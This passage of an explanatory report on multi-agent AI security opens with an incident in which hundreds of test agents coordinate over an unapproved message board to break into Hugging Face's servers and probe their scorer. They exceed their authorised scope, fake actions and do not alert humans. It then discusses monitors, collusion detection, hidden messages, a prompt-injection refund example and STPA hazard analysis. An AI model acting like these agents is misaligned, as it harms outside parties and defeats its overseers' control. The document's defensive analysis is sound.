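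METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running after it submits its answer, so it cannot learn from the scoring, but it can arrange for other agents to learn something from it. METR concedes that, without more experiments, it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

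### How joining spread

Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials also found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share of these agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

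This is a broad measure of participation. It includes preparatory work such as searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials, and some agents may have helped only briefly. A language model did the classification.

More agents seem to have joined because of news of the success than because of direct orders. METR had language models analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents, while 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the models' labels carefully.

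These agents read about an opportunity and gave their own reasons for taking it. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This differs from the spread of a malicious prompt, where an agent follows an instruction that someone planted.

That agent's reasoning looks like conformity, but the rise to 90% doesn't show that conformity drove the whole group. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, had the same goal and read the same news. Hundreds could have made the same decision even if none was influenced by what the others were doing. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing copies of the model the exploit, with and without evidence that other agents had joined. METR could not run this experiment on the main research model because OpenAI had restricted access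 to the model after the incident.

OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes that they generalised this to improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it, because the models' persistence and the rewards they received for cheating could also have contributed.

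### Which agents declined

METR describes only one agent that refused to take part at all. That agent concluded that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and that it should avoid the activity. Others may have stayed out because they were busy, so the under 10% of agents that did not take part cannot all be counted as refusals.

Some agents set narrower limits. One kept investigating Hugging Face's systems but decided not to reboot or delete the company's machines. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset through an account it had found on a hacked server. An agent, apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

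No agent is known to have warned a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. Others raised the matter on the message board, which they treated as an authority. OpenAI could give agents a clear way to report problems, but the incident gives little reason to expect that many would use it.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

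METR infers that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It classified about 60 of the 100 agents as mainly trying to learn this or gain access to the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI instead writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Fortune gave a similar explanation in July.

METR's account fits the agents' beliefs better, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. But the two motives overlap. METR notes that records of other agents' attempts could reveal both how the scorer worked and how to solve a task.

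The evidence for either reading has weaknesses. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that model could be too charitable to agents like itself. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report discloses.

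Prevention depends on the motive, because better protection for the answers would not deter an agent that wants to understand the scorer. Telling the agents exactly how scoring worked might have kept them away from Hugging Face, but they could then have passed the test by submitting their forged flags.

### Whether stronger isolation would have been enough

Many of the problems were conventional security failures. The sandboxes were separate, but the agents could all write to the same repository. The agents had no direct internet access, but flaws in the repository's software gave them an indirect route. OpenAI's staff also saw warning signs weeks before the breach and let the tests continue. The emergent failure came from interaction between the agents, which had separate tasks but pooled their discoveries, recruited one another and joined an attack that none of them had been asked to make.

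If OpenAI had blocked all routes to the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they wrote to one another. They could still have done damage inside OpenAI. They had already knocked the repository offline on 4 July, and their cheating could have made the test results misleading.

Without a place to leave messages, the agents could not have recruited one another, but one agent might still have attacked alone. On 13 May, an agent in training used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise in July to one instance of the research model. But METR reports that one agent was the first to access files and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI's timeline describes agents reusing one another's discoveries. A lone agent might therefore have managed a smaller or slower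 breach, but neither report establishes how far it would have got.

Detection is harder to separate from the emergent failure. On 27 June the alarm worked and responders found the message board, but they did not think it serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI says that even after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the communication between agents. OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found and erased the board, but agents in the new tests were leaving messages again within a day.

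OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which checks models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Isolating the agents would therefore have protected Hugging Face more reliably than trying to change how they influenced one another. But isolation is an option only where agents don't need to work together. The personnel and IT agents that set up a new employee's accounts must share information, so their owner would also have to control what they can persuade one another to do.

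### ASI07 and ASI10 against the record

ASI07, OWASP's entry on insecure communication between agents, seems to describe the board well. Messages had no built-in authentication, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. In response, the agents introduced digital signatures, and by the end of the day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

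Signatures are one of the controls recommended for ASI07, but here they helped the agents trust one another's instructions as the agents continued to break into systems. The entry is written for channels that should exist and need protection, whereas this one should not have existed. Checking whether messages suited the agents' tasks would have exposed the problem only if OpenAI had been monitoring the repository for messages.

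ASI10, on rogue agents, fits the agents' conduct but not its cause. They clearly exceeded their authorised scope, as OWASP's definition requires, but no outsider had compromised them, and whether they were "malicious" depends on whether the word requires a wish to do harm. METR found that agents often recognised their actions were out of scope, while OpenAI has described them as trying to solve the test. The threat-table definition of T7 in the older list is a closer match, since it covers misaligned behaviour without malicious input.

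OWASP's controls for rogue agents would still have been useful, since they include monitoring agents, isolating them and revoking their privileges. But the entries have no way to describe how the group changed from a few agents interested in Hugging Face to nearly all of them. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's class of "emergent insider threats" also fits poorly, because it covers agents that attack one another, and these agents cooperated against an outsider.

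A threat model for Hugging Face could have covered the break-in more easily. The intruder used exposed credentials and software flaws to reach private data, and the company needed much the same defences against a program as against a person.

### Changes since August

OpenAI is adding "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination" to the behaviours that its staff must escalate. A rule like this could have changed the decision on 27 June, because it requires staff to escalate coordination even if no one has found a breach. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also plans to train agents to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels.

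These measures apply to one company. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that on 28 August its security experts still saw open questions about industry standards, controls and governance. METR has called for independent investigators to examine such incidents, including whether copies of a model colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

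Researchers have begun to use the case in new frameworks. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* to argue that an assessor should trace information as it moves between places and gains influence. One credential, for example, went from a public dataset to the message board, and agents then used it to break in. Tracing information this way could show how a note turned into a group project. An assessor would still need to measure separately how many agents had joined and how quickly.

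### The four questions

| Question | The breach of Hugging Face | The spread of participation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker? | Yes, the agents themselves, with no outsider directing them | No outsider; agents drew one another in |
| Compromised agent or broken rule? | No outsider compromised the agents, but they exceeded their authorised scope | Agents used a channel that nobody had approved |
| Harm if each agent ran alone? | Possibly, though probably on a smaller scale | No, joining requires a group |
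| Control that would have stopped it? | Blocking indirect internet access, or stopping the test after the first alerts; OWASP lists isolation and monitoring | No shared place to write, or an alarm for unauthorised coordination; ASI07 secures messages but doesn't ask whether the channel should exist |

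## Access control, monitoring and fault tolerance for groups of agents

Isolation doesn't help when agents have to share a service or exchange work, but their operators can use methods that predate language models. Access control determines who may do what. Run-time monitoring watches a system and intervenes when it is about to break a rule. Fault tolerance keeps a group working when some of its members fail. All three extend to groups of agents, but how far depends on practical matters such as whether anyone can see all the agents' traffic and whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

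### Permissions and signatures

Access control usually follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) points out that designers can apply the principle more precisely when permissions depend on what a program has already done. One example in the paper is a policy that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file.

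Rules like this matter for agents because a series of individually permitted actions can have a result that nobody authorized. Chu calls this semantic privilege escalation. If the personnel agent may read staff files and post on the department's noticeboard, access control that examines each action separately would let it read a salary and then post it. Schneider's kind of rule would block the post. But if the personnel agent reads the salary and the IT agent posts it, a rule that tracks each agent separately fails, and the operator has to track both agents together. A rule that no agent may post after any agent has read a file would prevent the leak, but also most of the agents' work.

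Signatures stop anyone from forging or altering a message, but a compromised or mistaken agent can still sign whatever it sends.

### A shared quota and its owner

The 50 booking agents brought down a service that could handle 200 requests a second, even though each agent kept to its own limit of 10. A shared quota would have prevented this. The operator keeps one counter for the whole service, admits at most 200 requests a second, and queues or refuses the rest, no matter how many agents there are or how they behave.

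The operator still has to decide whose requests to admit. One fair method gives every agent an equal share, then divides whatever the less active agents leave unused among the others. Suppose 20 agents each try to send 2 requests a second and the other 30 each try to send 10, for a total of 340 a second.

| Control | Each of the 20 light users gets | Each of the 30 heavy users gets | Total load |
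|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 per agent | 2, until the service fails | 10, until the service fails | 340 |
| Limit of 4 per agent | 2 | 4 | 160 |
| Shared quota of 200, divided fairly | 2 | 5.3 | 200 |

The limit of 4 also keeps the service running, but it wastes a fifth of the capacity.

A queue helps only with short bursts. If the agents keep sending 500 requests a second to a service that can handle 200, the queue grows by 300 every second. After ten seconds, a new request has 3,000 ahead of it and waits 15 seconds, so the operator eventually has to reject some requests.

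Only the operator of the shared service can set such a quota, unless the agents' owners agree to report their traffic to a common counter and trust one another's reports. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) explain why such an agreement is difficult in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*. Organisations whose agents work together have no shared security authority, keep separate logs, and cannot simply pool those logs because of legal and privacy rules. Their position paper argues from plausible scenarios rather than measurements, but the obstacles it describes are familiar.

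Some resources have no owner. If several countries' agents manage fishing fleets on the same lake, each country can limit its own catch, but nobody can enforce a limit on the total. That would require the countries to create an institution with that power, rather than a piece of software.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and can only halt it. The monitor knows what the program has done so far. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that an enforceable rule therefore has to meet three conditions:

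1. The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. To enforce the rule "no message after reading a file", the monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". If the program tries to send a message in the second state, the monitor halts it.

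These conditions do not limit the monitor to one agent. Schneider allows the target to be an entire system, so an operator can treat all 50 booking agents and their service as one target. "No more than 200 requests in any second" is then a safety property, because the 201st request breaks it and sending fewer requests afterwards cannot undo that. Overload is a property of the group, but preventing it is in principle no harder than enforcing a limit on a single agent, provided the monitor can observe the whole group.

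Schneider also proves that several monitors together enforce exactly the combination of their separate rules. If fifty monitors each limit one agent to 10 requests a second, the agents can still send 500 requests a second in total. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not limit the total.

Availability is harder to enforce because "every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property. A request that is still waiting might get its answer later. Schneider notes that a maximum waiting time solves this problem, since a violation becomes visible as soon as the time runs out. But a monitor can't stop time from passing. Under a steady 500 requests a second, the booking service's queue reaches 1,000 requests after 3.3 seconds, and anyone who joins it then will wait at least five seconds. An operator who has promised a maximum wait of five seconds must start refusing requests at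 that point. Halting the service would technically prevent a longer wait, but leave everyone without bookings. A monitor that can delay, refuse or reorder requests is therefore much more useful here than one that can only halt the system.

### Rules that compare runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies the rules that fail Schneider's first condition. It represents a run as a sequence of states, called a trace, and a system as the set of all traces it can produce. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so whether a trace is acceptable can depend on which other traces the system can produce.

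Response times illustrate the difference between an ordinary property and a hyperproperty. Suppose a service handles the same number of requests in each of three runs, with average response times of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.7 seconds. The rule "the average in every run is below one second" is an ordinary property, and the third run breaks it. The rule "the average over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty, and the service satisfies it because the overall average is 0.9 seconds. The third run alone is not enough to determine whether the service complied with the second rule.

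Checking secrecy often requires comparing one run of a system with another. Under the requirement of noninterference, the actions of users with access to secrets must have no effect on what other users observe. To check a run, an assessor has to ask what the other users would have observed if those actions had not taken place.

Both kinds of rule can apply to pricing agents. A regulator can enforce a price cap with a monitor that blocks any price above it. A rule against charging more than competition would produce is different because it depends on a hypothetical market. In the market that Fish and colleagues simulated, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92 when each unit cost 1. At a unit cost of 1.50, the same demand formula would give a competitive price of 1.90. If both sellers charged 1.90, a monitor that tracked only prices could not distinguish near-monopoly pricing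 from ordinary competition.

A regulator that knew the sellers' costs and the demand for their products could calculate the competitive price in advance and use it as a cap. The regulator would still make the comparison, but before the monitor started. In practice, the regulator's figures would be out of date or incomplete. A cap of 1.60 would prevent most of the overcharging when the sellers' cost is 1, but would forbid competitive prices when it is 1.50. In Schneider's analysis, a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than the intended one, but it will then forbid some acceptable behaviour.

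A tester can make the comparison directly in a simulation. For example, the tester could run the same pricing agents many times with and without their rival's past prices, and require the average price with that history to be at most 5% higher than without it. Only the averages would be informative, because language models vary from run to run. The baseline would be imperfect, because agents without a price history may also be worse at finding the best price. In a live market, a regulator cannot make the same comparison, because it cannot repeat last year with different agents.

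Restricting an agent can also break a rule of this kind. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing at random. An observer cannot rule out either value of the secret, because both outputs are always possible. A new version that always outputs the secret produces only outputs that the old version could have produced, but it reveals the secret. Similarly, an update could stop a pricing agent from occasionally undercutting its rival. The agent would charge only prices that the old version might have charged, but average prices could rise.

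Clarkson and Schneider show that hyperproperties can also describe groups of systems. They treat several systems as a single system whose state records what each one is doing. Their example is diversity, which requires systems to perform the same function but differ in their internal details. An operator who wants agents that don't share a blind spot is asking for something similar.

| Rule | What the checker must observe | Can a monitor enforce it? |
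|---|---|---|
| No agent sends more than 10 requests a second | One agent in one run | Yes |
| All the agents together send at most 200 | All the agents in one run | Yes, at the shared service |
| No price exceeds a fixed cap | One agent in one run | Yes |
| No client waits more than five seconds | All the agents in one run | Only if it can also control the queue |
| Prices are no higher than under competition | Several runs, or a reliable estimate of the competitive price | Not directly |
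| Agents do not share a blind spot | Several agents on many questions | No, but a test can estimate it |

Some monitors are designed to detect signs of coordination instead of high prices. Chu reviews Colosseum, a framework that checks whether agents' behaviour is statistically dependent. Rival petrol stations would fail this check even if they competed fiercely, because they respond to each other's prices and have similar wholesale costs. Chu also reports on a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It separated colluding from honest agents perfectly when the collusion schemes resembled those in its training data, but performed substantially worse on unfamiliar ones.

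Hidden messages are difficult to exclude because ordinary language allows so many choices of wording. Chu estimates that these choices can carry several bits of information per token (a word or part of one). At three bits per token, a 200-token message could hide up to 600 bits, enough for a sentence of about 75 characters. Chu argues informally, without proving a theorem, that this limits detection. The limit hardly matters for pricing agents, since they can keep prices high without exchanging any messages.

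### Secure parts in an insecure whole

Checking each agent thoroughly before connecting them does not rule out these difficulties, because two agents that each keep a secret can still reveal it together. Suppose a new hire's salary grade is a digit from 0 to 9. The IT agent picks a random digit and sends it privately to the personnel agent, which adds it to the grade and publishes the last digit of the sum. If the grade is 7 and the random digit is 5, the sum is 12 and the personnel agent publishes 2.

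A reader who sees only the 2 learns nothing about the grade, because every grade was equally likely to produce it. Suppose the IT agent then publishes its random digit, 5, in a routine log. That digit alone also reveals nothing about the grade, but a reader who sees both digits can work out that the sum was 12 and subtract 5 to get the grade, 7. Each agent passes the test "nobody can learn the grade from this agent's output", even though the two outputs together reveal the grade.

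The computer scientist John McLean analysed the general problem in the 1990s. Components that each satisfy a secrecy requirement can violate it when connected, because each component's guarantee depends on what the rest of the system does. McLean also proved that this kind of secrecy is not a property of single runs, a result Schneider relies on. This is why secrecy does not combine as neatly as the rules that Schneider's monitors enforce. CPS-VO's *Verification of Hyperproperties* (2015), which describes a research project led by Clarkson, still called building secure systems from secure components "an important and unsolved problem".

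The practical response is to test the connected system. In the salary example, a reviewer could find the leak by reading both agents' public output. But when the agents have different owners, each owner can review only their own half of the system.

### Agreement despite faulty agents

Fault tolerance starts from the assumption that some members of a group will fail. The hardest failures are Byzantine, a term for participants that may do anything, including telling different lies to different people. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed them in 1982. If *f* participants may be faulty and messages carry no signatures, the honest ones can be sure of reaching agreement only if the total number *n* satisfies

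***n* ≥ 3*f* + 1**

Ten agents can therefore tolerate three faulty ones, and four can tolerate one.

A group of three agents cannot tolerate even one faulty agent. Suppose a coordinator tells a purchasing agent and a planning agent whether to order materials. The two must make the same choice, and they must follow the coordinator if it is honest. The purchasing agent hears "order" from the coordinator, but the planning agent claims to have heard "wait". The planning agent may be lying, in which case the purchasing agent must order, or the coordinator may have told them different things. The purchasing agent can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to order in both. By the same reasoning, a planning agent that was told "wait" has to wait, so the two make different choices if the coordinator told them different things.

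If the coordinator is the liar, the planning agent receives "wait" from the coordinator and "order" from the purchasing agent. By the same reasoning, it must wait, so the two honest agents do different things. The argument extends to larger groups. If nine agents could tolerate three faulty ones, three participants could each simulate three agents and tolerate one faulty participant, which is impossible.

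The system can tolerate more faulty agents if the agents can trust some part of it. If messages were signed, the purchasing agent could ask to see the coordinator's message, which the planning agent could not forge. A trusted program that collects all the votes would also help, because no agent could tell it two different things. Ten agents could then tolerate four faulty ones by simple majority, as long as the honest agents all vote the same way. Chu describes a defence for agents' memories that also relies on a majority. It stores a claim only if several sources agree, and it needs more than half of them to be honest. A company that owns all its agents can easily provide a trusted program to collect votes, but agents with different owners may not agree on whom to trust.

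Chu argues that classical Byzantine methods do not apply to language-model agents, because the agents' outputs vary, nobody can verify their reasoning, and the number of compromised agents can grow during an attack. The last point is sound. The guarantee for a group of ten agents holds only if at most three are compromised, so a malicious prompt that spreads from three agents to a fourth breaks it. Variation in outputs is a smaller obstacle than Chu suggests. Honest agents may word the same decision differently, but an operator can have them choose from fixed options and let ordinary software exchange the votes.

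The greater limitation is that agents can agree on a wrong answer. If an honest coordinator misreads a chart, a perfect protocol ensures that every honest agent accepts the same wrong number. Having all ten agents read the chart themselves may not help, because if they share a model, all ten can misread it, and the bound allows only three failures.

An operator can plan for this by counting models as well as agents. To tolerate a flaw in any one model, a group of ten must run no more than three agents on each, which requires at least four models. Larger groups of exactly 3*f* + 1 agents also need at least four, because three models with at most *f* agents each cover only 3*f* agents. But if two of the models share a weakness because their training data overlapped, up to six of the ten agents could fail together.

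Counting agents also assumes that each one is a separate participant. Ko and colleagues warn that colluding agents can outvote an honest minority. In an open marketplace, a single attacker might create enough accounts to outvote the honest agents.

### Participants with interests of their own

The Byzantine model classes participants as honest or faulty, but a pricing or bargaining agent may be neither, because it follows the rules only when that benefits its principal. In the BAR model, which Aiyer and colleagues proposed in 2005, a participant can be Byzantine, altruistic or rational. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when it is against their interests, while rational ones follow it only if they cannot do better by deviating. The researchers applied the model to a backup service whose users store one another's files. A rational user would like to store files on other people's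 computers without offering space in return. The protocol therefore has to make cooperating more beneficial to such users than deviating, and also withstand some users who behave arbitrarily.

If the operator of the booking service divides the 200 requests a second in proportion to what each agent asks for, every agent has a reason to exaggerate. When all 50 ask for 10, each gets 4. If one asks for 20 instead, it gets 7.8 and the others drop to 3.9. Under the method that gives every agent an equal share first, an agent that already wants more than its share gains nothing by asking for more. It could still gain by opening a second account, so the operator would also have to tie accounts to verified owners.

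Designs like this protect a service that its participants want to keep running. Tacit collusion is harder to prevent because sellers keep prices high by following their incentives, and the customers who lose have no part in the protocol. A marketplace could try to change the incentives by sending more customers to the cheapest seller. In the simple two-seller game, where colluding earned 10 a round and undercutting earned 15 once, sellers did better by colluding if they valued next round's profit at 56% or more of this round's. If the marketplace's change raised the profit from undercutting to 20, the threshold would rise to 71%. Sellers who value next round's profit at 90% would still collude unless undercutting earned more than 46.

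A protocol can also withstand any one rational participant deviating alone but fail when several deviate together. A cartel of vending-machine agents is such a group, so a designer would have to check coalitions as well as individuals.

### Whether controls work across layers

Chu's survey also includes the Layered Attack Surface Model, which maps where defences are missing. The model divides agent systems into seven layers and attacks into four classes by how long they take to do harm, giving a grid of 28 cells. The table shows how many papers the survey assigns to each cell and marks the seven cells for which the survey found no defence. A paper can appear in more than one cell.

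| Layer | Immediate | Within a session | Across sessions | Dormant or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 13 | 9, no defence | 4, no defence | 6, no defence |
| Reasoning and planning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tools | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3, no defence |
| Coordination between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1, no defence |
| Add-ons, models and other components | 8 | 3 | 1, no defence | 0, no defence |
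| Governance and records | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Chu counts documented attacks in three of the seven undefended cells. That count is probably too low, because the survey places a benchmark of eight backdoor strategies among the dormant attacks on foundation models. "No defence" means only that none of the survey's 15 classes of defence is claimed to cover the cell, and Chu does recommend several measures against dormant backdoors, including checks on where a model came from. The remaining 21 cells may be less well defended than they look, since Chu counted what defences are claimed to cover, not what they have stopped.

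One person assigned all the papers to cells, and some of the survey's references are wrong, including one that credits the Agent Smith experiment to the wrong researchers. So the general pattern is more credible than the exact counts. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did their own review in *LLM agents security duality* and reached a similar conclusion. They found that defences for prompts are well established, while work on interaction between agents remains "largely exploratory".

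Chu goes further and claims to prove that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. The proof assumes that the control reads information only from its own layer and that the attack changes nothing outside the layer it targets. The control then receives the same information whether or not there is an attack, so it raises an alarm equally often. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is nearly contained in its assumptions.

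Many controls do not satisfy the first assumption. Five of the survey's 15 classes of defence cover two layers, including human review and the monitoring of behaviour over time. Chu replies that most deployed defences read from a single layer but accepts that the proof does not cover defences with wider access.

Harmful attacks often violate the second assumption. In one of Chu's hypothetical cases, a customer sends a support agent a PDF with a hidden instruction to approve certain refunds above $500 without verification. The agent saves the instruction to memory and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund six weeks later. The instruction was in the agent's memory, but the harm occurred when the agent used its refund tool. Requiring a person to approve refunds above $500 would have stopped the payment without any check of the memory. If an attack on memory changed nothing in any other layer,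 the agent's tool calls and messages would stay the same, and the attack would do no harm.

The proof's reasoning applies to the booking overload even though there is no attacker. Each agent's limiter checks only that agent's requests, which look the same whether the other 49 agents are busy or idle.

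## Hazard analysis without an attacker, and the dispute over what security should include

Someone has to realise that the booking service's total traffic matters before a monitor can cap it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, helps people find rules like this cap. It starts from what people could lose and works back to the actions that could cause the loss, whether or not anyone intends it. Researchers and industry groups disagree about how much of this wider task belongs to agent security.

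### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Car ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off on arrival. A rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, and the ferries had moved the cars. The device, the cars and the ferries all worked as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses cases like this to show that an accident can happen without any part failing.

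Older methods of hazard analysis examine how each component could fail and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if components behave the same alone as together and don't affect one another through feedback loops. Interacting agents often violate both assumptions.

STPA instead describes a system as controllers that give commands to a process and receive feedback about it. A controller can give a harmful command because its picture of the process is wrong. Thomas (2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

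Some controllers exist only to manage a group, and the booking agents had no such controller. For example, if every airline chose its own schedule, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, even though each flight would be reasonable by itself. Air traffic controllers keep the aircraft apart and the traffic moving, sometimes by giving one flight a worse route.

### Two agents that share a set of servers

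Suppose a website runs on ten servers that can each handle 100 requests a second. A speed agent starts more servers when customers wait too long. A cost agent shuts down any server that has handled no requests for two minutes.

When traffic jumps from 800 to 1,200 requests a second, the speed agent starts four more servers. Each needs three minutes to load its data, so after two minutes the cost agent finds four idle servers and shuts them down. The speed agent starts four replacements, and the cycle repeats.

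The site is now receiving 200 more requests a second than it can handle. After ten minutes, 120,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes two minutes to reach the front of the queue. The company is also paying for servers that never handle a request, so both agents are failing at their own goals. Without the cost agent, the site would have had room for 1,400 requests a second after three minutes.

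An STPA analyst would begin with the losses, meaning harm to anything stakeholders value. Here, the losses are that customers can't use the site and the company wastes money.

The next step is to name the hazard, a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here, the hazard is that the site has less working capacity than its traffic requires. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to mention individual components at this stage, because naming one cause too early can hide others. This rule is especially useful for groups of agents. For the booking service, the hazard would be "requests exceed what the service can handle", which leads the analyst to compare the total with 200, a step that MAESTRO's procedure does not include.

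Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that working capacity must always cover the traffic. The analyst then draws the control structure, in which two agents control the same servers and neither can command or inform the other. Leveson and Thomas note that this arrangement lets controllers act quickly but can lead them to make false assumptions about each other.

The analyst next asks how each command could cause a hazard:

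| Problem with the command | Speed agent: start a server | Cost agent: shut down a server |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | The site stays short of capacity during a surge | Idle servers waste money |
| The agent gives it | Extra servers waste money if the delay has another cause, such as a slow database | The site loses a server that it needs or is about to need |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time | New servers arrive too late | An old server stops before its replacement is ready |

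STPA also covers commands that last too long or stop too soon, but that applies to continuous actions such as braking.

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why an agent would give a harmful command. The cost agent treats "no recent requests" as "not needed" because its feedback doesn't include whether a server is still starting or how much traffic the site is receiving. If it had that information, it could follow a more specific constraint: never shut down a server, even one that is still starting, unless the remaining working servers can carry the current traffic with 10% to spare. During the surge, the ten working servers can carry 1,000 requests a second and the constraint requires 1,320, so the new servers would stay on.

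The designers could instead give both goals to one agent or let the speed agent overrule the cost agent. The analysis defines what the system must achieve, and the designers choose how to achieve it.

Reliability engineers, who keep online services running, already use STPA for such problems. Google's reliability team has adopted it, according to an article published by USENIX, a computing association. According to slides from a talk published by USENIX (2025), a hazard gives engineers time to act before a loss occurs. A 2021 outage at Google, which BestHub describes second-hand, illustrates this. Software that adjusts computing quotas received wrong usage figures and set a quota far too low, but the reduction took effect only weeks later. Engineers could have prevented the outage if they had noticed the hazard in the meantime.

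### The same analysis with an attacker

Young and Leveson adapted the method for security in their 2013 paper *Systems Thinking for Safety and Security*, calling it STPA-Sec. They reasoned that safety and security specialists both try to prevent losses and could share their techniques. In STPA-Sec, the losses may include stolen data, and the analyst considers deliberate causes as well as accidental ones, but the control structure and the search for harmful commands stay the same.

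An attacker could, for example, send the cost agent false usage figures so that it shuts down busy servers. The constraint on remaining capacity would still protect the site, as long as the attacker could not also falsify the traffic figures it relies on. A team can therefore record sabotage and ordinary conflict between the agents as two causes of the same hazard.

### STPA for language-model agents

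Researchers have recently begun applying STPA to AI agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a coding agent that a company uses internally. The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. The paper finds that the team could order the agent to stop and still fail to prevent harm, because the order takes too long to reach the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly warns that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly.

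*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) combines STPA with rules about where data may flow. It argues that research on such rules has focused too narrowly on prompt injection. A rule that keeps medical notes out of tickets the whole department can read would have protected the new hire's file, whether an attacker or an honest agent tried to put them there.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards found include both accidents, such as the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors, and attacks, such as someone tampering with a system's description to steer the analysis.

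These studies mostly examine one AI system and the people and software around it, so they don't show how well STPA handles many agents with competing goals. In *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, Axelsson (2020) considers independent systems that share responsibility for safety, security and privacy. This setting is closer to a marketplace of agents, but the paper predates agents built on language models.

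Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, report that it found every cause that older methods found, plus many more, at a much lower cost. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes the method as labour-intensive. Even ten different agents with ten commands each would give an analyst 400 combinations of command and problem to consider, and each could be harmful in several contexts.

Language models also make the control structure harder to draw. The cost agent has one command, but an agent that can write and run code has an almost unlimited number. An analyst can miss an unintended channel. OpenAI's agents communicated through a software repository, which a diagram might have shown only as a place to fetch files. Leveson and Thomas do ask analysts using STPA to consider what happens if a controller gives a safe command and nobody follows it.

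When agents have different owners, an analyst may find the right constraint but have no one to enforce it. In STPA, high petrol prices can count as a loss because drivers are stakeholders. But Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around what its designers can control, and neither station's designers control the other's prices. Leveson and Thomas also recognise regulation and law as forms of control, so the analysis could still identify what a regulator would have to do.

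### Testing the whole group in stages

STPA identifies ways a loss could happen but does not estimate how often it will. For that, an operator has to run the agents together. Reid and colleagues recommend four stages that gradually increase the possible damage:

1. Simulations put the real agents in a simplified virtual environment.
2. Sandbox tests add realistic conditions while keeping the agents isolated.
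3. Pilots use the agents for real work on a small scale, with extra human oversight.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for both known and unexpected failures.

If two stages give different results, the operator should find out why before continuing.

The server agents show why one stage of testing is not enough. Their conflict would not appear in a simulation where servers start instantly, but it would appear in a sandbox with the real three-minute delay. A pilot could hide it again if an engineer had to approve each shutdown, and Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision can mask coordination problems in this way.

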